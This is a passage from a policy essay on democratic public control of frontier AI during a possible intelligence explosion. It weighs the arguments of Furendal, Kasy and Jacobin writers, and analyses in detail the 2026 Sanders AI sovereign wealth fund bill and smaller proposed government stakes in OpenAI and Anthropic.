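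The speed of an intelligence explosion makes the conditions harder to meet. The leading project in the earlier illustration pulled far ahead within 27 months, less than a four-year presidential term, so the next election could come too late to matter. Inspectors, courts and legislators would need to be able to learn of a decision and block it within weeks.

### Other meanings of "democratising AI"

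Companies often say they are democratising AI when they mean that more people can use it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase. Democratising use means making AI systems easy for many people to get and operate. Democratising development means helping a wider range of people design and build them. Democratising profits means spreading the money from AI to more people, and democratising governance means giving more people influence over decisions about AI.

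These aims can conflict. A company that publishes its weights gives everyone a chance to use and adapt the system, but it also makes an irreversible decision for everyone else, including people who might have voted against it because of the risk of misuse. Seger and colleagues argue that wider access is only one part of democratisation, and that democratic governance has a special role because it offers a way to settle such trade-offs. Democratic public control, as used here, is a demanding version of that fourth aim, democratic governance. Widespread free access to a chatbot does not provide it, nor do payments to the public.

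In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part directly in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that this demand is poorly grounded in democratic legitimacy, that it duplicates existing institutions, and that participation uses up resources in ways that create new injustices. He also warns that popular decisions can overlook serious moral problems. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

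Much of this is persuasive for ordinary AI products. A firm that makes photo-editing software does not need a mandate from voters, and a citizens' panel on each update would waste time. The argument about legitimacy gets weaker as the power involved grows, because a project that could disarm a government would have the kind of power over people that normally requires their consent. Most of the complaints about cost also do not apply to the four conditions, which require officials whom the public can watch and dismiss. This is close to Himmelreich's own recommendation.

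### Three hard cases

Suppose a state owns its country's only frontier AI developer, and nobody can vote the ruler out. The law might call the company the property of the people, but Furendal warns that a small political elite can abuse collective ownership when the state is undemocratic. Even if the company's managers obeyed the state perfectly, citizens could not replace the people giving the orders and would probably find it dangerous to object. Nationalizing a private developer in such a state would put its income and model weights under the same ruler who controls the army.

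A second country has free elections, but its president has sole command of a secret AI project. This case is harder to judge because voters chose the president and can choose another. But voters cannot hold the president responsible for a project they have never heard of, and courts cannot review orders that nobody challenges. The president might also use the project's political advice or surveillance to win the next election. Winning an election entitles the president to hold office for a fixed term, but not to use such a system alone. The arrangement would be much more democratic if legislators from several parties had access to the project and had to approve its major uses, even if most of the technical work stayed secret.

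In the third country, a public fund owns shares in AI companies and pays every citizen an equal dividend, but never votes. Citizens might know exactly what the fund owns and be able to replace its managers at any election, which would give them democratic control over the fund but not over the AI. Anthropic, an AI company, has already done something similar by putting 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into what it calls its Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth around $70 billion at the offer price.

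Voting its shares would not always help the fund. If it bought every ordinary share in Anthropic, it would have 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any director if the founders voted together and the trust also opposed it. The dividend would still help by spreading the income from AI, since people with money of their own are harder to intimidate. But the payments would depend on companies and governments that the recipients could not overrule.

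### Which rights bear on which danger

Whether a form of public ownership would help depends on which rights it transfers and which of the four routes to concentrated power it needs to block. Voting rights have no separate entry in the table because they help mainly when there are enough of them to choose the board. The rights to hold the weights and direct how AI is used matter most for preventing a coup, since plotters could finish long before the next shareholder meeting. Controlling the developers would not be enough to stop people from losing their bargaining power, because much of the decision to replace them lies with the employers, ministries and armies that use AI.

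| Route to concentrated power | Rights that matter most | What a public body could do with them |
|---|---|---|
| One project's lead grows | Appointing directors, holding the weights, directing use | Slow the research or give other projects access |
| Income moves to owners | Income | Share profits and gains in value among citizens |
| Rulers and firms stop needing people | Directing use, in workplaces and the state as well as at developers | Keep people in posts where they can refuse orders |
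| A small group seizes power | Holding the weights, directing use | Prevent secret use and check for hidden loyalties |

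## The argument for public control, premise by premise

The case for democratic public control of frontier AI has five premises:

1. During an intelligence explosion, whoever controls frontier AI gains power that nobody else can check.
2. Under private ownership, a few people who do not answer to the public hold that power.
3. Public control would make the people who hold it answerable.
4. Public control would not create a worse concentration of power in the state.
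5. Governments could set it up in time, and it would last.

One can accept the danger described in the first two premises without accepting public ownership as the remedy. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders consider the concentration of power among technology oligarchs the most urgent risk AI poses. Yet in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they prefer another solution over taking shares in the companies.

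How far the first premise holds depends on how fast AI research accelerates and whether rivals keep up. The last two premises are the most disputed. Many opponents of public control fear governments more than companies. New public institutions also usually take years to set up, and an intelligence explosion might not leave that much time.

### How far private owners already answer to the public

US senator Bernie Sanders warns in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that a "handful of billionaires" could determine humanity's future "with virtually no democratic input". But AI companies do answer to governments. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline the same day, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken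 its latest AI models offline* (2026).

The public gained little from this. Anthropic said that the order did not specify the national security concerns behind it, so citizens had little to judge it by. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed a separate order that let developers volunteer their most advanced systems for government vetting before release. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

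The premise about private owners is therefore too broad. Owners answer to officials when officials choose to act, but that is different from answering to the public. Officials also have to know about a system before they can restrict it. Knowing about Fable was easy because Anthropic had already released it widely, but learning about a model kept for internal use would be harder.

### Furendal's four reasons for collective ownership

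Furendal gives four reasons for collective ownership, two about justice and two about democracy. He offers them as parts of different arguments, not as steps in a single one.

The best-known reason for public control is that AI companies trained their systems on other people's work. If a system imitates a particular artist, a licensing scheme could pay that artist and leave the company privately owned. Licensing would do little for most people, because one person's data is worth almost nothing by itself. Furendal mentions companies that help people sell their data, but most of their users can earn only $5 to $15 a month. Many people also agreed to terms of service long before they had heard of training data. The programming forum Stack Overflow sold AI developers access to answers its users had been writing since 2008. When contributors complained, it pointed to a clause that made the answers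 its property.

Furendal therefore prefers to treat the data as a commons, like shared land. In the 1790s Thomas Paine argued that people who lose access to the earth when others make it private deserve compensation, and he proposed a grant for everyone at 21. If AI companies have made a digital commons private, they owe the public something on the same grounds.

A sceptic can object that data differs from land because a company that copies a website leaves it there for everyone else. Furendal replies that the first companies had a unique opportunity to train on an internet full of human writing. AI-generated text is now diluting that writing, and training on AI-generated text may make later systems worse. This reply is weaker today than it was in 2024, because developers have kept improving their systems quickly, partly by training them on problems whose answers a program can check.

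Even if the argument about data succeeds, it shows only that people deserve compensation, as Furendal recognises. A grant to every citizen could provide that compensation while the companies kept every vote and all their model weights. Sanders moves from income to control without much explanation. He begins with AI's origins in "our collective intelligence" and concludes that the wealth must benefit humanity, but his plan would also give the government voting shares and equal representation on company boards. A songwriter earns royalties when a radio station plays her song, but she does not get to choose the station's programmes. The case for public control of AI therefore needs a reason other than the public having supplied the data.

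The other reason from justice concerns the welfare state. Automation could shrink the revenue that pays for public services, because machines and unemployed workers don't pay income tax. Higher taxes on capital might replace that revenue, but Furendal sees a political advantage in ownership. Many people think of taxes as the state taking someone else's money, whereas citizens who own shares receive dividends from their own property. This advantage shrinks if the state has to take the shares first, since opponents could easily call that expropriation. Sanders would get the shares through a one-time 50% tax that companies would pay in stock. The People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank that supports the idea, estimates that this would transfer more than $1 trillion.

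Furendal's argument from democracy is that people should have a say in decisions that apply to them. Even if AI executives want the same things as most voters, no voter gave them the authority to decide. He cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued in 1985 that if democracy is right for governing the state, it must also be right for governing companies. But Dahl's argument would cover supermarkets as well as AI developers, so anyone content to let private owners run supermarkets under laws passed by parliament needs a further reason to treat AI differently.

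Furendal's further reason is that very powerful companies threaten democracy itself. Companies lobby for weaker rules, and they can also limit what governments do without lobbying. If investors can easily move their money abroad, politicians may drop a tax that voters want before anyone threatens to leave. AI could give its owners much more of this influence.

He considers the case for collective ownership most compelling here because the other problems have milder remedies. A government can compensate people for their data, tax capital and regulate dangerous products, but AI companies could undermine all of these measures if they became too powerful for the government to make them comply. Public ownership would put elected representatives inside the companies, where the decisions are made.

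But a company strong enough to defeat regulation might also be strong enough to defeat nationalisation. The government would have to act while it was still the stronger of the two, and at that point it could regulate instead. Ownership would mainly add protection in case the balance of power later shifted.

### Kasy on who chooses what AI is for

The economist Maximilian Kasy argues more directly for control in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (2025). He describes AI as building systems that maximise a measurable objective. A social media feed might maximise the time people spend on it, for example, and a hiring program might screen out applicants who seem likely to join a union. Kasy thinks people usually object to such systems because they disagree with the objective, not because the system has failed to achieve it.

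Those who control the inputs choose the objective. Kasy lists these inputs as data, compute, expertise and energy, and calls them the "means of prediction". Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI*, a review of his book, compares them to Marx's means of production, the factories and machines whose owners had power over workers.

The mathematics of training helps explain why so few organisations have enough of these inputs. Kasy gives a formula from Google DeepMind researchers for a language model's average prediction error, *L*:

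L = A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28 + L₀

*N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the amount of training text. *A* and *B* are constants, and *L₀* is the error that remains however large the model and its training data become. Halving the part of the error that comes from the model's limited size takes about 7.7 (2 to the power of 1/0.34) times as many weights. Halving the part that comes from limited data takes about 11.9 times as much text. The computing needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so halving both parts takes about 90 times as much computing, an increase that universities and small companies cannot keep up with.

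Kasy also explains why giving everyone rights over their own data would not solve the problem. Suppose volunteers share their health records with an insurer under a system that perfectly protects their identities. The insurer learns which publicly known characteristics predict a disease and refuses to cover anyone with those characteristics. Someone who shared nothing can lose their insurance because of what the insurer learned from others.

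He concludes that people affected by an AI system should decide its objective together. One way is to select a representative group at random, as courts select juries, and have it meet regularly to hear evidence and make decisions. Another is "liquid democracy", in which everyone can either vote on an issue or hand their vote to someone they trust.

Unlike the argument about data, this one does support a public right to control AI, since it is about who sets the system's aims. But Kasy did not design it for an intelligence explosion. He rejects the assumption that AI will improve itself exponentially, and that rejection has become harder to defend as AI does more of the work of AI research. His randomly selected groups would need time to learn and deliberate, and in an intelligence explosion they might have only weeks. He also treats failures to pursue the chosen objective as secondary, but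 if an AI system did not reliably do what its owners wanted, replacing the owners with a citizens' panel would not fix it.

### Socialists for and against nationalisation

Sanders's plan set off an argument among American socialists in the summer of 2026, much of it in the magazine *Jacobin*. Dustin Guastella supported him there in *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the public built AI and should own it. Investors were planning to put some $700 billion into the industry that year, and Guastella warned that taxpayers might have to rescue it if this turned out to be a bubble. He wanted the government to nationalise any companies it bailed out, so that it would not repeat the mistakes of 2008.

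Ben Burgis went further than Sanders in Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*. He argued that executives who predict their products will eliminate huge numbers of jobs can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair.

The bailout argument supports giving the public control as well as income, because a government that rescues a company can demand votes and board seats in return. But it applies only when AI companies are failing. In an intelligence explosion, the leading companies would probably be richer than ever and not need a rescue.

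Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* criticises Sanders from the left. It argues that workers can bargain for better pay because employers need their knowledge and skills, and that employers want AI because it could supply the same knowledge more cheaply. The essay calls AI a "weapon of class war from above" and says nationalising it would not change this.

That is a good objection to a public fund that only collects profits. Such a fund might even support faster automation, which would raise the dividends. The objection is weaker against a public owner with control rights, who could build tools that make skilled workers more useful, or could slow the development of systems that replace them. Even then, employers could keep replacing people with the AI they already had.

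In The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, Evgeny Morozov argues more broadly that socialists tend to treat technology as neutral equipment that a new owner can simply use for better purposes. He cites David Noble's work on factory automation, which showed that companies with several ways to automate chose those that moved knowledge from the shop floor to management, even when this made production less efficient. Companies have also shaped AI through commercial choices, building closed, general-purpose models in distant data centres and giving them a conversational style that encourages certain kinds of use and attachment.

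Morozov adds that using AI changes what people want, so a public board cannot first establish society's values and then have engineers apply them. He would like cities, cooperatives and political movements to run many AI projects, with enough resources to try different designs and abandon those that fail.

He mainly criticized Aaron Benanav, who has proposed an economy in which elected boards, advised by experts, decide on large investments. Benanav replied in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that experiments compete for scarce resources. A school can try existing AI tools without asking anyone. But if a new system for a whole school district would take 20% to 30% of the annual investment budget for education, somebody has to decide what to give up for it. Benanav wants that decision to be open and democratic, and he denies that his plan treats technology as neutral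 or values as fixed.

Morozov answered in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* that he was worried about alienation and had never accused the boards of holding back innovation. He argued that people will not feel that values chosen by a distant committee are their own, however good those values are.

Benanav has the stronger position on frontier AI. Training a leading model takes far more money and compute than a city or cooperative could usually spare, so a country full of small experiments would still need to decide who ran the largest projects. But Morozov is right that design matters, especially for power. A government that took over a closed AI system would also gain the ability to decide who could use it and to cut off anyone it disliked. Besides changing who owned the system, it would have to change how the system worked, for example by giving independent inspectors permanent access.

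Other critics on the left doubt that nationalisation would give the public control. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) objects that under Sanders's plan the same executives would keep running the companies, with the state as their "junior partner". Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) says that public ownership does not guarantee democracy. It wants the people whose lives AI is reshaping to make the decisions, rather than leaving them to elected officials. It also cites Cecilia Rikap's warning that American nationalisation would be unjust to people in other countries, whose data helped train the models. Case (2026), in *Nationalization*, fears that putting AI under one state's control would strengthen the rivalry between countries.

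These disagreements show that the claim that public control would make the holders of power answerable is ambiguous. If "public control" means democratic control, the claim is true by definition, and the difficulty is building institutions that provide it. If it only means that the state owns shares, the claim may be false, because the companies would answer to officials whom citizens might be unable to hold to account. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) expresses doubt that a large public stake would produce the results its supporters want, given how much political power the very rich have in the United States.

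### Competing private owners as a check on power

Classical liberals, who want to limit the power of government, would rather have many private owners than a single public owner. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a variety of AI models and sources of knowledge is itself a safeguard against concentrated power. If the government owned part of a developer, decisions about what the developer's models may say would become political.

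R Street also warns that companies often capture the public bodies that are supposed to control them. In the late 1970s the economist Alfred Kahn helped oversee the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares in the United States. He concluded that the industry had such a strong hold on the board that abolishing the board was the only effective way to help passengers.

The People's Policy Project argues that private ownership offers little protection from the state. It was responding to the economist Dean Baker, who had asked why any progressive would want to give Trump more power over business, mentioning his pressure on the broadcaster CBS. The think tank points out that the government owned no part of CBS, or of Anthropic when the company had to take Fable offline. Trump has done much less with the companies the government does own. The most important example the think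 tank finds from his first term is that he stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company, from outsourcing some IT jobs.

The Trump administration used a "golden share", which carries special veto powers, to stop U.S. Steel from closing a plant in Illinois. The think tank R Street takes this as a sign of how politicians could pressure AI companies, while the People's Policy Project, also a think tank, sees it as evidence that public shareholding has been fairly harmless.

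The People's Policy Project is right that presidents can bully companies the government does not own. But a power company gives a president few opportunities to spy on opponents or win an election, so a president's restraint toward one is a poor guide to how he would treat frontier AI. The think tank also argues that ownership would let the government act without waiting years for a new law or regulation. That speed would help during an intelligence explosion, but it would also help an official who wanted to misuse AI. Supporters of public ownership also cannot choose which politicians will have these powers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes Trump saying that he and Sanders "have certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics.

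Competing companies limit one another's power while their systems are about equally good. Customers who dislike one company's prices or censorship can switch to another, and rivals can help expose its mistakes. This protection weakens if one project gets far ahead, and it doesn't help workers whose employers are competing to replace them.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a private owner can also restrain the state. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work.

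The department had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August 2026. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

As a private company, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, explain why in public and go to court. The managers of a government laboratory would have found this much harder. But a few unelected executives had chosen the limits Anthropic defended, and the Pentagon could still have got what it wanted if all of Anthropic's competitors had agreed to the same uses.

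A public developer would need its own way to refuse government orders. For instance, the law could let its board or staff reject an order and take the matter to court. Without such a protection, nationalising Anthropic would probably have let the Pentagon win their argument over surveillance.

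## Public shareholding in AI companies

Public shareholding would leave AI developers as companies but make the public one of their owners. Americans were discussing two versions in 2026. Senator Sanders wants the public to hold half the shares of every large AI company and to vote those shares. OpenAI and the Trump administration have talked about much smaller stakes, which would probably give the public some income but little or no control.

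### What the Sanders bill would do

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would tax any company with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Because the test is revenue, a laboratory that sold nothing and lived on investors' money would owe nothing, even if an intelligence explosion began there.

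Companies would pay the tax in newly created shares, enough to give the public half of each company. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out, a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more, not 50, and give them all to a public fund. Someone who held 60 of the original shares would still have 60, but their stake would fall from 60% to 30%. If the company tried to underpay, the public's stake would rise to 60%, which would take 150 new shares instead of 100.

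| Owner | Before the tax | After the tax | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of 60 shares | 60% | 30% | 24% |
| Holders of the other 40 | 40% | 20% | 16% |
| Public fund | 0% | 50% | 60% |

Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would owe the fund an equal number.

The bill would require companies that combine AI with other businesses to separate the two within 90 days. Alphabet, for example, would have to turn its AI work into an independent company that shared no directors with the rest of the group. The deadline is very short compared with the break-up of the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s, which took about two years after the company agreed to it. Firms with other businesses would also be barred from "hold"ing an AI company, but the bill doesn't specify whether a minority stake counts, so it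 is unclear whether Amazon would have to sell its shares in Anthropic.

A new seven-member body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint the commissioners from congressional leaders' lists, with the Senate's consent. The Senate majority leader would list candidates for the chair and the seats reserved for labour, AI expertise and national security. The Speaker of the House would list candidates for the vice-chair and the seats reserved for experts in pension funds and privacy. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. Commissioners would serve five years, could not own shares in the companies, and could not work for those companies for five years afterwards.

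The commission would also put representatives on each company's board. Directors normally have to serve the company and its shareholders, but these representatives would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the shareholders' expense. Shareholders could not sue them for doing so. American Action Forum interprets the clause barring such lawsuits as also protecting private directors who vote with the commission's representatives.

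### Where the payments would come from

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, proposes a yearly payout of 5%. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab*, a hostile opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, values half of the top seven AI companies at only about $2.5 trillion. A 5% payout on that amount would be less than $400 per person. The bill covers many more companies, which may explain some of the gap.

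The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments, health care, education, housing and similar purposes. It does not guarantee anyone a direct payment, because Congress would still have to vote for the spending and decide how to divide it.

Turning shares into cash would be harder than the office's arithmetic suggests. Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, notes that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its half of each company would shrink to about 30% within a decade. It could use its votes to demand dividends instead, but private shareholders would be entitled to the same amount per share. Paying the public $350 billion would therefore take $700 billion in dividends, well above the roughly $420 billion that large technology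 companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025.

The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz devised the tax on which Sanders based his bill. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they suggest that the government could borrow against the shares. They also think the stake is so large that the fund could sell some shares regularly without losing influence over the companies. That might be true for a few years, but the fund would start with exactly half the votes, so even its first sale would end its guaranteed veto.

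### What half the votes would allow

In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, a merger or a change to a company's charter normally needs more than half of all the votes. A fund with exactly half could block either one, but would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass it. If every private shareholder voted against the fund's candidates for the board, the election would end in a tie and the existing directors would stay. A court could then appoint a custodian to deal with the deadlock.

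In a listed company, though, some private shareholders never vote. The founder in the earlier example has 62% of the votes through special shares. The bill would give the fund half of every class of share, including the founder's, leaving the fund with 50% of the votes, the founder with 31% and everyone else with 19%. If a fifth of those other votes went unused, the fund would win by 50 to 46 even if every other vote cast went against it. It could then choose the whole board, which is more than the equal representation Sanders described. The bill would require the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allowed.

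Anthropic and OpenAI would be harder cases. At Anthropic, the trust and the founders' company each hold their power through a single special share. The fund would apparently receive a matching share of each kind, but the bill does not specify how to divide the votes between the old and new shares. If they were split equally, the trust could no longer elect its directors without the commission's agreement. OpenAI's nonprofit might have to share its power over the board in the same way. The commission could use this position to insist on more caution than the trustees or the nonprofit wanted, or to overrule their caution.

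If the fund's directors held a majority on the board, they could dismiss the chief executive, refuse to pay for a training run or order an outside inspection. But the fund would not hold the model weights, and its directors would not decide from day to day who used the systems and for what. They would learn about an unreleased model mainly from the executives they were supposed to supervise.

Citizens would learn even less. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and a report on its work inside the companies every year, but the report could leave out confidential company information. The clause requiring this report also contains a drafting mistake. It covers the work of commissioners who sit on company boards, but another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner, so read literally, it applies to nobody.

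### The smaller stakes under discussion

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund before Sanders introduced the bill. The bill's findings quote the company's wish to include people "not invested in financial markets". According to the findings, Anthropic also proposed a sovereign wealth fund, which would "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread wealth. Shaping behaviour implies some control, which OpenAI's wording does not suggest. The Congressional Research Service describes the two companies' papers more cautiously, as policy frameworks that support broadly shared prosperity.

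In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) cites a person familiar with the talks who said they were very preliminary. According to *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), Altman wanted every leading American developer to put a 5% stake into a national fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil money. That would probably require a vote in Congress.

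Tom's Hardware noted in *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would take part in OpenAI's proposal. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not talked to the White House about a government stake. Altman then said that the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies", according to Smillie's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

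Each person's payment would be small. At the $1.25 trillion valuation in OpenAI's latest funding round, 5% of the company is worth $62.5 billion. A fund that paid out a twentieth of that each year would give every American about $9. Adding a 5% stake in Anthropic, worth around $70 billion at its offering price, would raise the payment to just under $20.

President Trump's interest is less defined. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reported in June that he was discussing voluntary stakes and wanted Americans to be partners in the AI revolution. His advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. People close to the talks told Mueller (2026, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind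 of sovereign wealth fund. David Sacks, until recently Trump's chief adviser on AI, opposed government stakes altogether (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

The most likely model for a Trump deal is the 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel that the government acquired in August 2025. As Harrell (2025) explains in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, the Biden administration had awarded Intel nearly $8 billion to build factories in the United States, and Intel was behind schedule. The Trump administration could have tried to recover money, but instead it sped up the payments and released Intel from most of its obligations under the grant in exchange for shares. Intel said at the time that the government would have no seat on its board and would vote with the company's directors on most matters.

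*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) values the government's Intel stake at five times what the government paid, and counts deals with more than two dozen companies. One of these, a 15% stake in the mining company MP Materials, made the Defense Department its largest shareholder, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*.

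But the public gave up Intel's firm commitment to build factories in exchange for shares in the company. An AI company might similarly offer shares in the hope of lighter regulation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call such voluntary deals "another form of corruption" and expect them to produce non-voting stakes that this government or the next could undo. Wilkins and Tucker are more favourable to public shareholding in general, but also complain that the administration made its deals with little or no public debate.

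None of these plans for AI companies was in force in early December 2026. The White House had released no details of its idea by July. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the Sanders bill as unlikely to pass under Republican control. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January and would then have to be reintroduced. In September, Sanders went further, announcing legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and repeating his call for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

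### Whether the Constitution allows the tax

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. Before the bill's text was public, the law professor Ilya Somin argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that seizing half a company's stock is confiscation, whatever the law calls it. Otherwise, he argued, the government could take over a house and call it a tax payable in land. Somin particularly emphasizes that Sanders wants to run the companies as well as share in their profits.

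Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that governments don't have to collect taxes in money. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds in Chesapeake Bay. The case is good evidence that taxes need not be in cash, but it is a weaker answer to Somin because company shares, unlike oyster shells, can carry voting rights.

The Congressional Research Service says only that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law. If they won and the government had to pay for the shares, it would owe $7 trillion, about as much as it spends in a year. Congress could make the tax easier to defend by taking non-voting shares, but it would lose the control that distinguishes this bill from an ordinary tax. Trump's approach mostly avoids the problem because, as Harrell notes, a company that has formally agreed to give the government shares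 is unlikely to sue.

### A government that profits from the companies it regulates

If a new safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and its yearly payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 per person. Politicians would have to explain the cut to everyone who received a payment. Axios made a similar point about a 5% public stake in OpenAI, which would give the government a financial interest in whether to restrict the release of an OpenAI model. Trump showed some enthusiasm for the role of investor when he said after the Intel deal that he "should be a stockbroker".

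Shareholding could also make bailouts more likely. According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren warns that a government with money in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong incentive to rescue them. The Sanders bill prohibits using the fund's assets for a rescue, but it would not stop Congress from using other money.

One defence of public shareholding is that the government already has a conflict of interest, because it taxes these companies' profits. Avi-Yonah recalls the economist Dean Baker's argument that the 21% corporate tax works much like a 21% share in every company's profits. Shareholding would still enlarge the conflict considerably, since the fund would gain or lose whenever share prices moved, years before there were any profits to tax.

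Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends keeping any public stake small and passive. A fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI would hold the stake, with few or no votes. Regulators and courts would handle safety. These protections are sensible for a fund meant to earn income, but they would rule out nearly everything Sanders hopes to do with the votes.

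### One owner for competing companies

Under the Sanders bill, a single commission would vote half the shares of every large AI company in the country. American Action Forum, a think tank, compares this to one person sitting on the boards of two rival companies, which US competition law prohibits. The bill would bar the commission from voting in any way that coordinates how competitors behave. The think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this rule when all the commission's representatives have the same goals.

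In an intelligence explosion, the more serious problem may be that the rule succeeds in preventing coordination. A company that slows down by itself can fall behind its rivals. A common owner could slow them all at once, which is perhaps the most useful thing it could do for safety. But the bill appears to forbid competitors from agreeing to delay their next models. Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". The commission could give them that ability only if the rule had an exception for safety.

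### Investors who take their money elsewhere

R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that the bill would destroy American leadership in technology. But the bill would make it hard for an existing company to avoid the law by moving its legal home abroad. A relocated company would usually still count as American if its original owners kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States along with a quarter of its staff or assets.

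Investors could more easily put new money elsewhere. Suppose the fund owns half of a taxed company worth $1,000 and private owners hold the other half. If the company raises $100 by selling new shares, it must give the fund an equal number for free. The company is then worth $1,100, and the fund's half is worth $550. The new investor will not pay $100 for less than $100 worth of shares, so the earlier private owners are left with $450. In effect, half of whatever the company raises goes to the fund. On the $110 billion investment OpenAI announced in February, the earlier owners would have lost $55 billion.

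Companies would borrow more and sell fewer shares, and some investors would prefer foreign developers or ones with too little revenue to owe the tax. If this slowed the purchase of compute, it could give parliaments and courts more time to respond to advances in AI. It could also let a foreign developer take the lead, and American voters would have no influence over that developer. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think companies might still prefer the tax to their current situation, because a law is more predictable than sudden orders like the one that made Anthropic take its Fable model offline.

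### Who would choose the commissioners

The bill requires less bipartisanship than Sanders's office implies when it says that Congress would provide a bipartisan list of names. Both leaders who draw up the lists belong to their chamber's majority party, and for five of the seven seats they need only consult the senior minority member of a committee. If one party held the presidency, the Senate and the House, it could fill four seats with its own supporters and pick the most agreeable outsiders for the other three.

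Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. But Federal Reserve governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so one president cannot normally replace them all at once. The commissioners' five-year terms would not be staggered, and one president could appoint all seven within months. Voters would then have to wait up to five years to change the commission's membership, even indirectly, which could be too long in an intelligence explosion.

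The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A law with the same wording covered the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and Trump dismissed two of its members anyway. The existing draft relies too much on the good faith of whoever is in power. Congress could make the commission harder to capture by staggering the terms and letting minority leaders fill some of the seats themselves.

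### How each plan would affect the four routes

If the bill's public representatives had a majority on the leading company's board, they could limit a runaway lead by delaying a training run or giving other projects access to the company's systems. They could not do this at a laboratory below the revenue threshold or at one run by a foreign government. A non-voting 5% stake would give the public no say over how fast the leading company advanced, and the government might prefer the company to grow faster.

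The plans differ mostly in how much they would offset the shift of income from workers to owners. If AI companies became ten times as valuable, the bill's payout would rise to about $10,000 per person each year, which would matter a great deal to a family without work. Stakes of 5% in OpenAI and Anthropic would pay less than $200. Even under the bill, private shareholders would keep half of the gains, and people outside the United States would receive nothing.

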